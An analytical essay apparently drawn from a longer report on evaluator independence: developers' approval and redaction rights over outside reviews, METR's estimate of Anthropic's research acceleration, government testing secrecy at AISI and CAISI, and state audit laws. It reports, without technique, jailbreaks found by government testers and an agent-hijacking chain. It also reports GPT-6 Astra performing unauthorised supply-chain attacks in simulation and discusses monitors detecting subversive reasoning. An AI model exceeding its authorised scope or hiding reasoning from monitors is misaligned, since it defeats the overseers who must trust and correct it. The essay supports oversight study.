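If 20% of reports are unfavourable and the developer blocks half of those, only about 11% of the published reports will be unfavourable. Readers could correct for this if they knew how many reviews had taken place, because every missing report in this example is unfavourable. An approval right therefore does the most harm when an NDA also bars reviewers from disclosing that the review took place.

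### Redactions that the reviewer can't disclose

The July and August 2026 exercise on OpenAI's monitoring systems had different terms. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a full 61-page internal report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. CNA reports that the two organizations could not independently disclose those redactions, unlike in some previous evaluations, and that they expect more transparency in future.

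OpenAI had good reason to keep the details of its monitoring private, especially while staff were still repairing it. The reason for barring reviewers from disclosing redactions is less clear, since a note that OpenAI had removed two paragraphs would hardly help an attacker. Without such notes, readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or the most important finding. They have to be equally suspicious either way, which hurts OpenAI if it redacted very little.

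The summary came out on October 22, 72 days after the exercise ended. Repairs may account for some of the delay. But where an agreement sets no deadline for redactions, a developer can hold up a report until it no longer matters. The time limit proposed in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would prevent this.

### The October negotiations

In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon backed "editorial independence" for assessors. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on October 5 both companies were still pressing for tight control over the content of evaluators' reports. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

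Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

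Neither reply flatly contradicts the two sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers' reports, and OpenAI could give up the right to approve the full text and still remove important passages. OpenAI's "standard practice" can't have covered the monitoring exercise, because METR and Redwood published their summary later that month without the right to disclose redactions. But the sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how hard either company pushed or whether these were only opening positions.

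### Anthropic's publication terms

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on October 15. Evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish. Those in the upper two tiers don't, but their publications are subject to redactions. Reuters reports that they may publicly challenge those redactions, and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

Anthropic may redact information such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News reports that METR can explain the nature of a redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content.

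The right to contest a redaction is useful even though readers still can't see the missing passage, because it keeps Anthropic from making an unreasonable cut quietly. METR can also comment on a redaction without starting a public dispute, for example by writing that Anthropic removed a customer's name and that the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Anthropic's reason for keeping approval rights over newcomers' reports doesn't fit SecureBio very well. Reuters reports that SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so the two had worked together before. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider publication rights after the current review.

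When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture's Faculty in September, it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report". By that standard, Faculty should publish its reporting terms with its first findings, so that readers know whether Anthropic approved the findings.

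### OpenAI's terms with Apollo

Apollo Research plans two reports on its work at OpenAI. One will cover whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers. The other will cover tests, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversive reasoning. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms allow broader redactions than those for METR's review at Anthropic, because "confidential" could describe almost everything Apollo sees.

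A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for leaving suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning. Apollo could search the training records for those rewards and, if it found them, publish the finding without quoting the engineer. The records would be stronger evidence than the remark, and using them instead would make the engineer harder to identify. If the records were incomplete, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation.

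The rule is a sensible safeguard against hearsay when Apollo can check the records, as it often can for training. It works less well for facts that exist mainly in people's memories, such as a worrying experiment that staff abandoned before saving the results. OpenAI could also attest to a narrower version of what the employee said. A refusal to attest would tell the public more if Apollo may name the subject. Readers would be alarmed to learn that OpenAI declined to say whether it had rewarded concealment, but they would learn very little if Apollo could say only that OpenAI declined an attestation.

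Among OpenAI's other assessors, Goodfire is to publish what it learns as the work progresses. The practice OpenAI described in October would presumably apply to METR and Transluce. Under that practice, confidential information is redacted, but there is a right to disclose major redactions.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shows how much a broad redaction right can remove from a report. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would stop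 it.

The project began before Anthropic announced its October terms, and Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, not just a few categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

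The main measurement behind the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the score rose by v₀ points a year before October 2025 and by v₁ points a year afterwards, the acceleration is

a = v₁ / v₀.

METR estimated that Anthropic had made about 1.9 years of progress at the old pace in a single year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 years.

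That interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the method matters at least as much as the statistical noise.

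According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

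### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included the detailed description of METR's data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Because of the cuts, METR also could not give more detailed estimates of the acceleration in AI development, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

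Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made its work harder for others to check. In his view, explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

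METR has judged redactions by whether its findings depend significantly on the missing material and, separately, by whether there is a good reason to remove it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, it concluded that its findings depended significantly on the redacted estimate of effective compute, and that there was a good reason to remove it. METR's transparency policy, published on October 14, requires it to tell readers when its findings depend on redacted material. As an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, METR also has the right to comment on whether a redaction is justified.

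The analysis of bottlenecks shows why readers need both answers. METR found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and this is a large part of why it thinks the acceleration could increase. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. The missing analysis therefore matters to the conclusion. Anthropic also has a plausible reason to withhold it, because a rival that learned which problems Anthropic had already solved would know where to spend its money. It might have been enough to withhold the data and publish how confident METR was about each possible bottleneck, though an outsider can't tell whether even that would have revealed too much.

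These criteria apply only to material that the developer removes from a text, so a developer can avoid them by leaving awkward material out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the February report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including the staff survey, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

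### Anthropic's own figures

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

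METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because no measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from two. Overall, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

Later figures from Anthropic were also lower than METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz recalls an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

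Some of the difference may come from what each figure counts. METR's estimate of about two covers every cause of faster progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then on the simplest reading the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it to 2, a factor of about 1.7. A company could truthfully report that AI had not doubled its speed while its models were improving twice as fast as before. But METR had read the private report and still thought the public one understated the acceleration, so the difference in counting can't be a complete defence.

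METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and came out on the same day. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The acceleration estimate is a weak test of whether Anthropic will let reviewers publish bad news. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares that month, and many investors would be happy to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's criticism of the August report is a better test, because it suggests that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording but evidently did not.

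### What a reader can still check

| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What the reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Scores of released models, and how the estimate changes with the method | Scores of unreleased models |
| Training compute isn't the cause | Very little | Anthropic's records of its training runs |
| AI accounts for most of the acceleration | Whether the reasoning is sensible | Interviews, surveys and staffing data |
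| No significant bottleneck is visible | Whether progress slows over the next year | Nearly all of the analysis |
| The August report understated the acceleration | The public wording against the private wording that has come out | The rest of the private report |

The unreleased models matter a great deal to the estimate. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that capabilities jumped once with Claude Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but that the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives codenames for three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases one, outsiders can measure it themselves. Until then, the public relies on METR's reading of scores that Anthropic supplied and that METR couldn't fully check,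 since it did not have unrestricted access to the models.

Readers can also test whether METR's findings fit together. In informal polls on Slack, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which may seem hard to square with a doubling of progress. But suppose AI makes a share s of the research work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The work as a whole then goes

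1 / (1 − s + s/12)

times as fast, which equals 2 when s is about 55%. So the two figures could both be right. This doesn't make the polls reliable, and METR itself treated them as very weak evidence.

METR acknowledges that its report is not transparent about the evidence and that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The caveats, the range of methods and the table of missing evidence at least show readers where they are relying on that judgement, which makes the report much more useful than an unqualified "about twice as fast" would have been.

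### Publishing and dissenting

A reviewer can have the right to publish a report without the right to dissent, which means telling someone who can act on it that the developer is wrong, and about what. A reviewer might be free to publish, for example, but have trouble dissenting because the developer had redacted every fact that supported the objection. METR and Redwood had the opposite terms in the monitoring exercise. They could be as critical as they liked in the 61 pages they gave OpenAI but could publish only a broad summary.

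METR has openly stated its disagreements with Anthropic, both in its review of the August report and in earlier reviews. Its staff don't all have to agree with one another either. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work, wrote that from her reading of it, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. This is stronger than the official view that crossing the early warning threshold was plausible. According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment accepted the estimate of about two. It would be useful to know what the others thought, and reviewers could routinely publish minority views.

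A reviewer should also be able to name the questions it could not assess, as Apollo's terms allow. METR disclosed that its roughly 15 interviews at Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics, and that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. Such disclosures reveal almost nothing about the withheld information, and without them readers may take "we found no evidence" to mean that the reviewer examined everything.

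Some objections should reach the developer's board. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to have direct contact with the board, and under the White House Accord an outside auditor's reports go to a committee of directors. The reported terms of the embedded agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern publication rather than contact with the board. Directors can read what METR publishes, but the public version of the acceleration report has gaps.

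Companies could easily close this gap by giving the board the unredacted report whenever they redact the public one. Directors already handle the company's secrets and have a duty to protect them, so fear of helping competitors is no reason to withhold anything from them. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would give the evidence to people outside the company's control but also increase the chance of a leak.

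### Whether secrecy can cover conclusions

Developers have much stronger reasons to redact evidence than conclusions. Laboratory instructions or a training method could help someone make a pathogen or copy a model, and would contain many thousands of bits of information. A verdict chosen from k possible answers contains at most log₂ k bits, so a reviewer who can only agree, mostly agree or disagree with a risk claim reveals at most about 1.6 bits, which is too little to let anyone do either.

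Even a few bits of information can be valuable. A competitor that learns AI has doubled the speed of a leading company's research also learns that the investment is worthwhile. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap could therefore have applied to the headline figure too, but Anthropic let METR publish that figure and withheld most of the evidence behind it, including the explanation of what was driving the speed-up.

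A detailed conclusion about risk, such as that a particular stage of training has no bottleneck, can also be useful to a developer's rivals. Reviewers can often handle this by being less precise, for instance by giving a range instead of a figure or by combining several stages into one judgement. Readers lose some detail but can still learn that the reviewer disagrees with the developer.

The strongest reason to withhold a conclusion itself is that it reveals a security flaw. If a reviewer finds that agents can evade a company's monitor, announcing this before the repair could encourage someone to look for the flaw. But this justifies a delay of only days or weeks, until staff have fixed it.

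OpenAI's rights over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation went well beyond this, covering all conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. Such a clause may still leave a reviewer a fair amount to say when testing a model that is about to go on sale. But an embedded reviewer's purpose is to learn what outsiders can't, so the same clause would cover nearly every conclusion worth publishing.

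## What government reviewers must keep secret

METR can contest a redaction at Anthropic because its contract gives it that right. Government reviewers have agreements with developers too, but criminal law also limits what they may disclose, and their superiors can order them to stop publishing. They also see things that few private reviewers can. Developers often give them access to models without safeguards, and officials can compare a developer's threat model with classified information about what attackers are doing.

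The two main bodies are Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, which the US government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in late 2026.

### What the agreements provide

According to MeriTalk, the American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a press release from CAISI's parent agency, describes what the agreements allow. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists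 from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

NIST listed several purposes for the agreements, including sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do, but it did not mention informing the public.

AISI's agreements are also voluntary, and they can give it extensive access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor users. It also switched off the account bans that would normally have interrupted the attacks. The two teams met roughly weekly from May to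 August 2025. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and could test again after each repair.

CAISI had less inside help with ChatGPT Agent and still found two new vulnerabilities. It first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

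OpenAI announced both sets of findings, along with AISI's view that the biological safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI published its own account of the work a day later. Neither institute appears to have published the contracts under which it tests models, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may approve or delay a government report.

### The duties in law

| Rule | What it protects | Who may see that material | Who decides on release |
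|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Companies' secrets and details of their operations | Officials who need it for their work | The agency, and a court if someone sues |
| US Freedom of Information Act, exemption 4 | Confidential commercial information from outside the government | The agency that holds it | The agency, after hearing the company, and then a federal judge |
| US classification | Information whose release could damage national security | People with a clearance and a need to know | Officials with classification authority |
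| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | Mainly security, intelligence, defence and foreign relations | People the government authorises | The government, and a jury if it prosecutes |
| UK Freedom of Information Act, sections 41 and 43 | Confidences, trade secrets and commercial interests | The department that holds it | The department, then the Information Commissioner and tribunals |

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, covers both what a company gives officials and what they learn by examining it. An official who discloses a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and, if convicted, loses their job. In practice, the institute can publish what the developer agrees to release.

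Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from a person or company. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, companies no longer need to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm. Information generally counts as confidential if the owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Before releasing such material, the agency normally notifies the company, which can object and go to court. A requester who is refused can also sue.

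Suppose CAISI tests the filter in the biological weapons example and finds that it misses 8% of dangerous requests. The developer supplied the filter's design, so exemption 4 clearly protects it. But CAISI measured the 8% itself, so a requester could argue that it didn't obtain the figure from anyone. CAISI might answer that the figure reveals something about the design. Since the Trade Secrets Act also covers a company's operations, a cautious official probably wouldn't volunteer the figure. The reviewer's judgement, which readers would most like to have, is the hardest thing to obtain, because another exemption protects internal advice and would probably cover a memo recommending that the developer delay the release.

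Classification is stricter. A 2009 executive order lets designated officials classify information the government controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order forbids classifying information merely to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider would struggle to prove that an official had done so. If CAISI learns from classified intelligence that a developer's threat model is wrong, it can explain why only to the developer's employees who have the right clearance.

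AISI is part of a British government department, so most of its staff are civil servants. The Official Secrets Act 1989 governs leaks. A civil servant who makes an unauthorised and damaging disclosure about security, defence or foreign relations risks up to two years in prison and can't use the public interest as a defence. The Act also covers information whose disclosure is likely to lead to a crime, which might include a working method for getting round a model's safeguards. It doesn't protect trade secrets as such, but AISI has to keep those under its agreements and the general law of confidence. An official who leaked a training method would therefore be more likely to face dismissal or a lawsuit than prison.

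Section 41 of the British Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a department obtained from someone else in confidence. Tribunals have generally held that a contract is not information that one party "obtained" from the other, so AISI might have to rely on section 43 to withhold its agreements with developers. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release is likely to harm commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Separate exemptions cover national security and material from the intelligence agencies.

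Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations and national security. They may request only the data they strictly need. Authorities can share confidential information with one another and, under suitable agreements, with regulators outside the EU. The authority that holds the information decides what to release, within EU and national law. It must consult the authority that supplied the information in some sensitive cases, such as those involving AI systems used by the police. EU law on trade secrets allows some exceptions, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Unlike CAISI and AISI, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model.

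### Four government tests

| Model | Who announced the result | What the institutes tested | What readers couldn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), 2024 | The US institute | Abilities and safeguards | Whether the institutes considered the results acceptable |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | Cyber abilities | How long AISI had, and which safeguards were on |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI, for the cyber scores | Cyber abilities and safeguards | Whether OpenAI's repair worked |
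| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently OpenAI first, then AISI | Behaviour in simulated cyber work | Whether AISI accepted OpenAI's case for release |

FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety Institutes* describes the first of these, which came out in November 2024, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Claude completed 90% of the cyber tasks at a non-expert level and 36% at the next level up. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use specialised software. The testers also got round its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. The institutes compared the model with three others and said they meant only to show relative improvement. Anthropic said it was pleased with the partnership, though a critic could have cited the same report as evidence that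 the safeguards failed.

AISI was more explicit about the limits of its evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges; before April 2025, no model had solved any at that level. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The findings are useful to anyone who runs a network, and the post ended with advice for them, but it did not cover Anthropic's argument about how risky the model was or whether the company's precautions were sufficient.

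AISI could keep publishing as the model changed. After its first post, it received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and included the updated results in a later analysis of how fast cyber abilities are growing. Readers can also compare results across its posts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview finished the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, the true rate for Mythos Preview could plausibly be from 7% to 65%, so the difference may be due to chance.

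#### The GPT-5.5 dispute

OpenAI planned to give the public a version of GPT-5.5 and rely on safeguards to keep most people from using its cyber abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI was unable to test that version properly, and OpenAI released it.

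Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He acknowledged that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. But he is right that the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance. Blocking every verified jailbreak shows that known attacks no longer work, but AISI had just shown how quickly experts could find a new one. AISI could check the fixes in the 2025 biology exercise, but with GPT-5.5 it found the fault and could not tell the public whether OpenAI had fixed it.

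#### Astra's behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence was a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

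AISI ran a different simulation to test whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks without permission. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI found that Astra did this without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both results can be true. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary programming, where it received about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, and worse in a cyber exercise where breaking the rules would help. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had a more reassuring picture. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, AISI provided a robustness test of a claim the developer relied on. AISI published a result about the model but did not say how far it weakened OpenAI's argument.

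AISI published its post on September 28, 25 days after the system card. OpenAI seems to have disclosed the test earlier, since Socket, a software security company, was already discussing it. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to its card that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

#### Testing models, not arguments

None of the posts AISI lists on its blog appears to review a developer's risk report the way METR has reviewed Anthropic's. AISI knows how to assess a risk argument, having published a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. It may review risk reports in private, which could be very valuable, but the public gets test scores and has to work out how they fit into the developer's argument.

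AISI does publish findings that companies might prefer to keep quiet, and it has disclosed its own mistakes. When its agents attacked real targets during a test in July 2026, AISI named the models and reported that 10 of 122 runs had gone wrong, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Legal secrecy and the voluntary agreements did not prevent that disclosure.

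### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the American institute, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). Officials also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing internally. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an intensifying debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

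None of the statutes required CAISI to stop publishing. It had already been sharing findings with the public while bound by the Trade Secrets Act, so the change came from an instruction by officials. Congress started asking about the silence in August. In November the centre was still not publishing, had no permanent director, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published in La Nación. Critics fear that officials could change or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

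Some of the centre's joint work still comes out through partners. In July, AISI published a preliminary assessment, carried out with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American models in cyber ability. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they often answered questions even after recognising that the information could be misused. Neither publication covers CAISI's view of an American developer's new model before release.

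Even the rules for government testing are largely secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* (Hale, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued several agencies to obtain the administration's voluntary testing framework. The White House science office then released 132 pages, nearly all of them greyed out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) could draw little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reports that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

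The administration may have good reason to hide test questions or intelligence about attackers, but it has a much weaker case for hiding the criteria it uses to judge models. Developers need to know the criteria to meet them, and the public needs them to judge whether officials treat companies equally. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

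### No power to insist

CAISI and AISI can't order a developer to give them a model, extend a test or wait for the result. Access can also differ between agencies of the same government. Transformer relays reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in April while CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, had no access to it.

Developers don't have to act on the findings either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. AISI also lacks regulatory powers, although Transformer thinks it has more influence in its own government. AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

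In the United States, other officials can block or delay releases. The government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. So a developer may well cooperate with a "voluntary" test because it fears what the rest of the government could do. That improves access, but the officials who can block a release are not the ones with the test results, and none of them has to explain the decision in public.

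### Secrecy's benefits and costs

The best argument for secrecy is that it lets reviewers use knowledge they could never publish. Suppose a developer claims that terrorist groups can't obtain a certain ingredient, so the model's help with the later steps hardly matters. If an intelligence agency knows that one group has the ingredient, the argument fails, and only a reviewer with a clearance can say so. A developer can't replace this expertise by hiring private reviewers. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told FedScoop in 2024 that much of the expertise on national security threats is naturally found in government.

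Secrecy also makes developers more willing to share models without safeguards, which are risky enough to justify strict rules. But private reviewers have received such models under ordinary contracts, and AISI has had some of the deepest access while publishing regularly. Developers evidently want AISI to protect their methods, but they do not seem to require it to keep every result secret.

The cost is that readers can't interpret silence. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have found problems that nobody disclosed. Let b be the probability that an institute publishes a worrying finding and g the probability that it publishes a reassuring one. If it tests a model and publishes nothing, the odds that it found something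 worrying change by a factor of

(1 − b) / (1 − g).

If an institute never publishes, b and g are both zero, the factor is 1, and readers learn nothing from its silence. If it publishes 80% of reassuring findings but only 40% of worrying ones, the factor is 3. If one test in five produces a worrying finding, silence after a test then raises the probability that it found something worrying from 20% to about 43%. Outsiders don't know b or g, and often don't know that a test took place, so a company can let people assume that the government approved its model.

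An institute could prevent most of this confusion by publishing a short notice after each release. It would list the version tested, the dates, and the subjects covered, and state whether it had unresolved concerns and whether it had been able to check the final safeguards. In a notice on GPT-5.5, AISI could have said that it had not verified the repair, without explaining how the jailbreak worked. If even the subject of a concern is classified, the institute could still disclose that it has a concern.

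## What audit laws entitle a reviewer to see and report

CAISI, METR and Apollo all see what developers agree to show them. A law could instead give reviewers a right to the evidence, and Illinois has passed one. The governor signed SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The act will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

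### What was in force in December 2026

No auditor can use the Illinois right yet, because the duty does not start until January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first grows large enough to qualify, whichever is later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year earlier, on January 1, 2027, but neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As amended, RAISE requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the outsiders, decides what they see and redacts what it publishes, and it could presumably comply by disclosing that it used nobody. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, calls the audit mandate Illinois's most significant departure from the other two states.

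Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside review of AI, but neither would have given a reviewer access to an unwilling developer. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety precautions. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have regulated the auditors, with a public register, rules of conduct and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill had created an audit duty by July 2026, when DLA Piper counted the Illinois law as the only one of its kind in the country. Any bill the legislature had not passed by August 31 lapsed.

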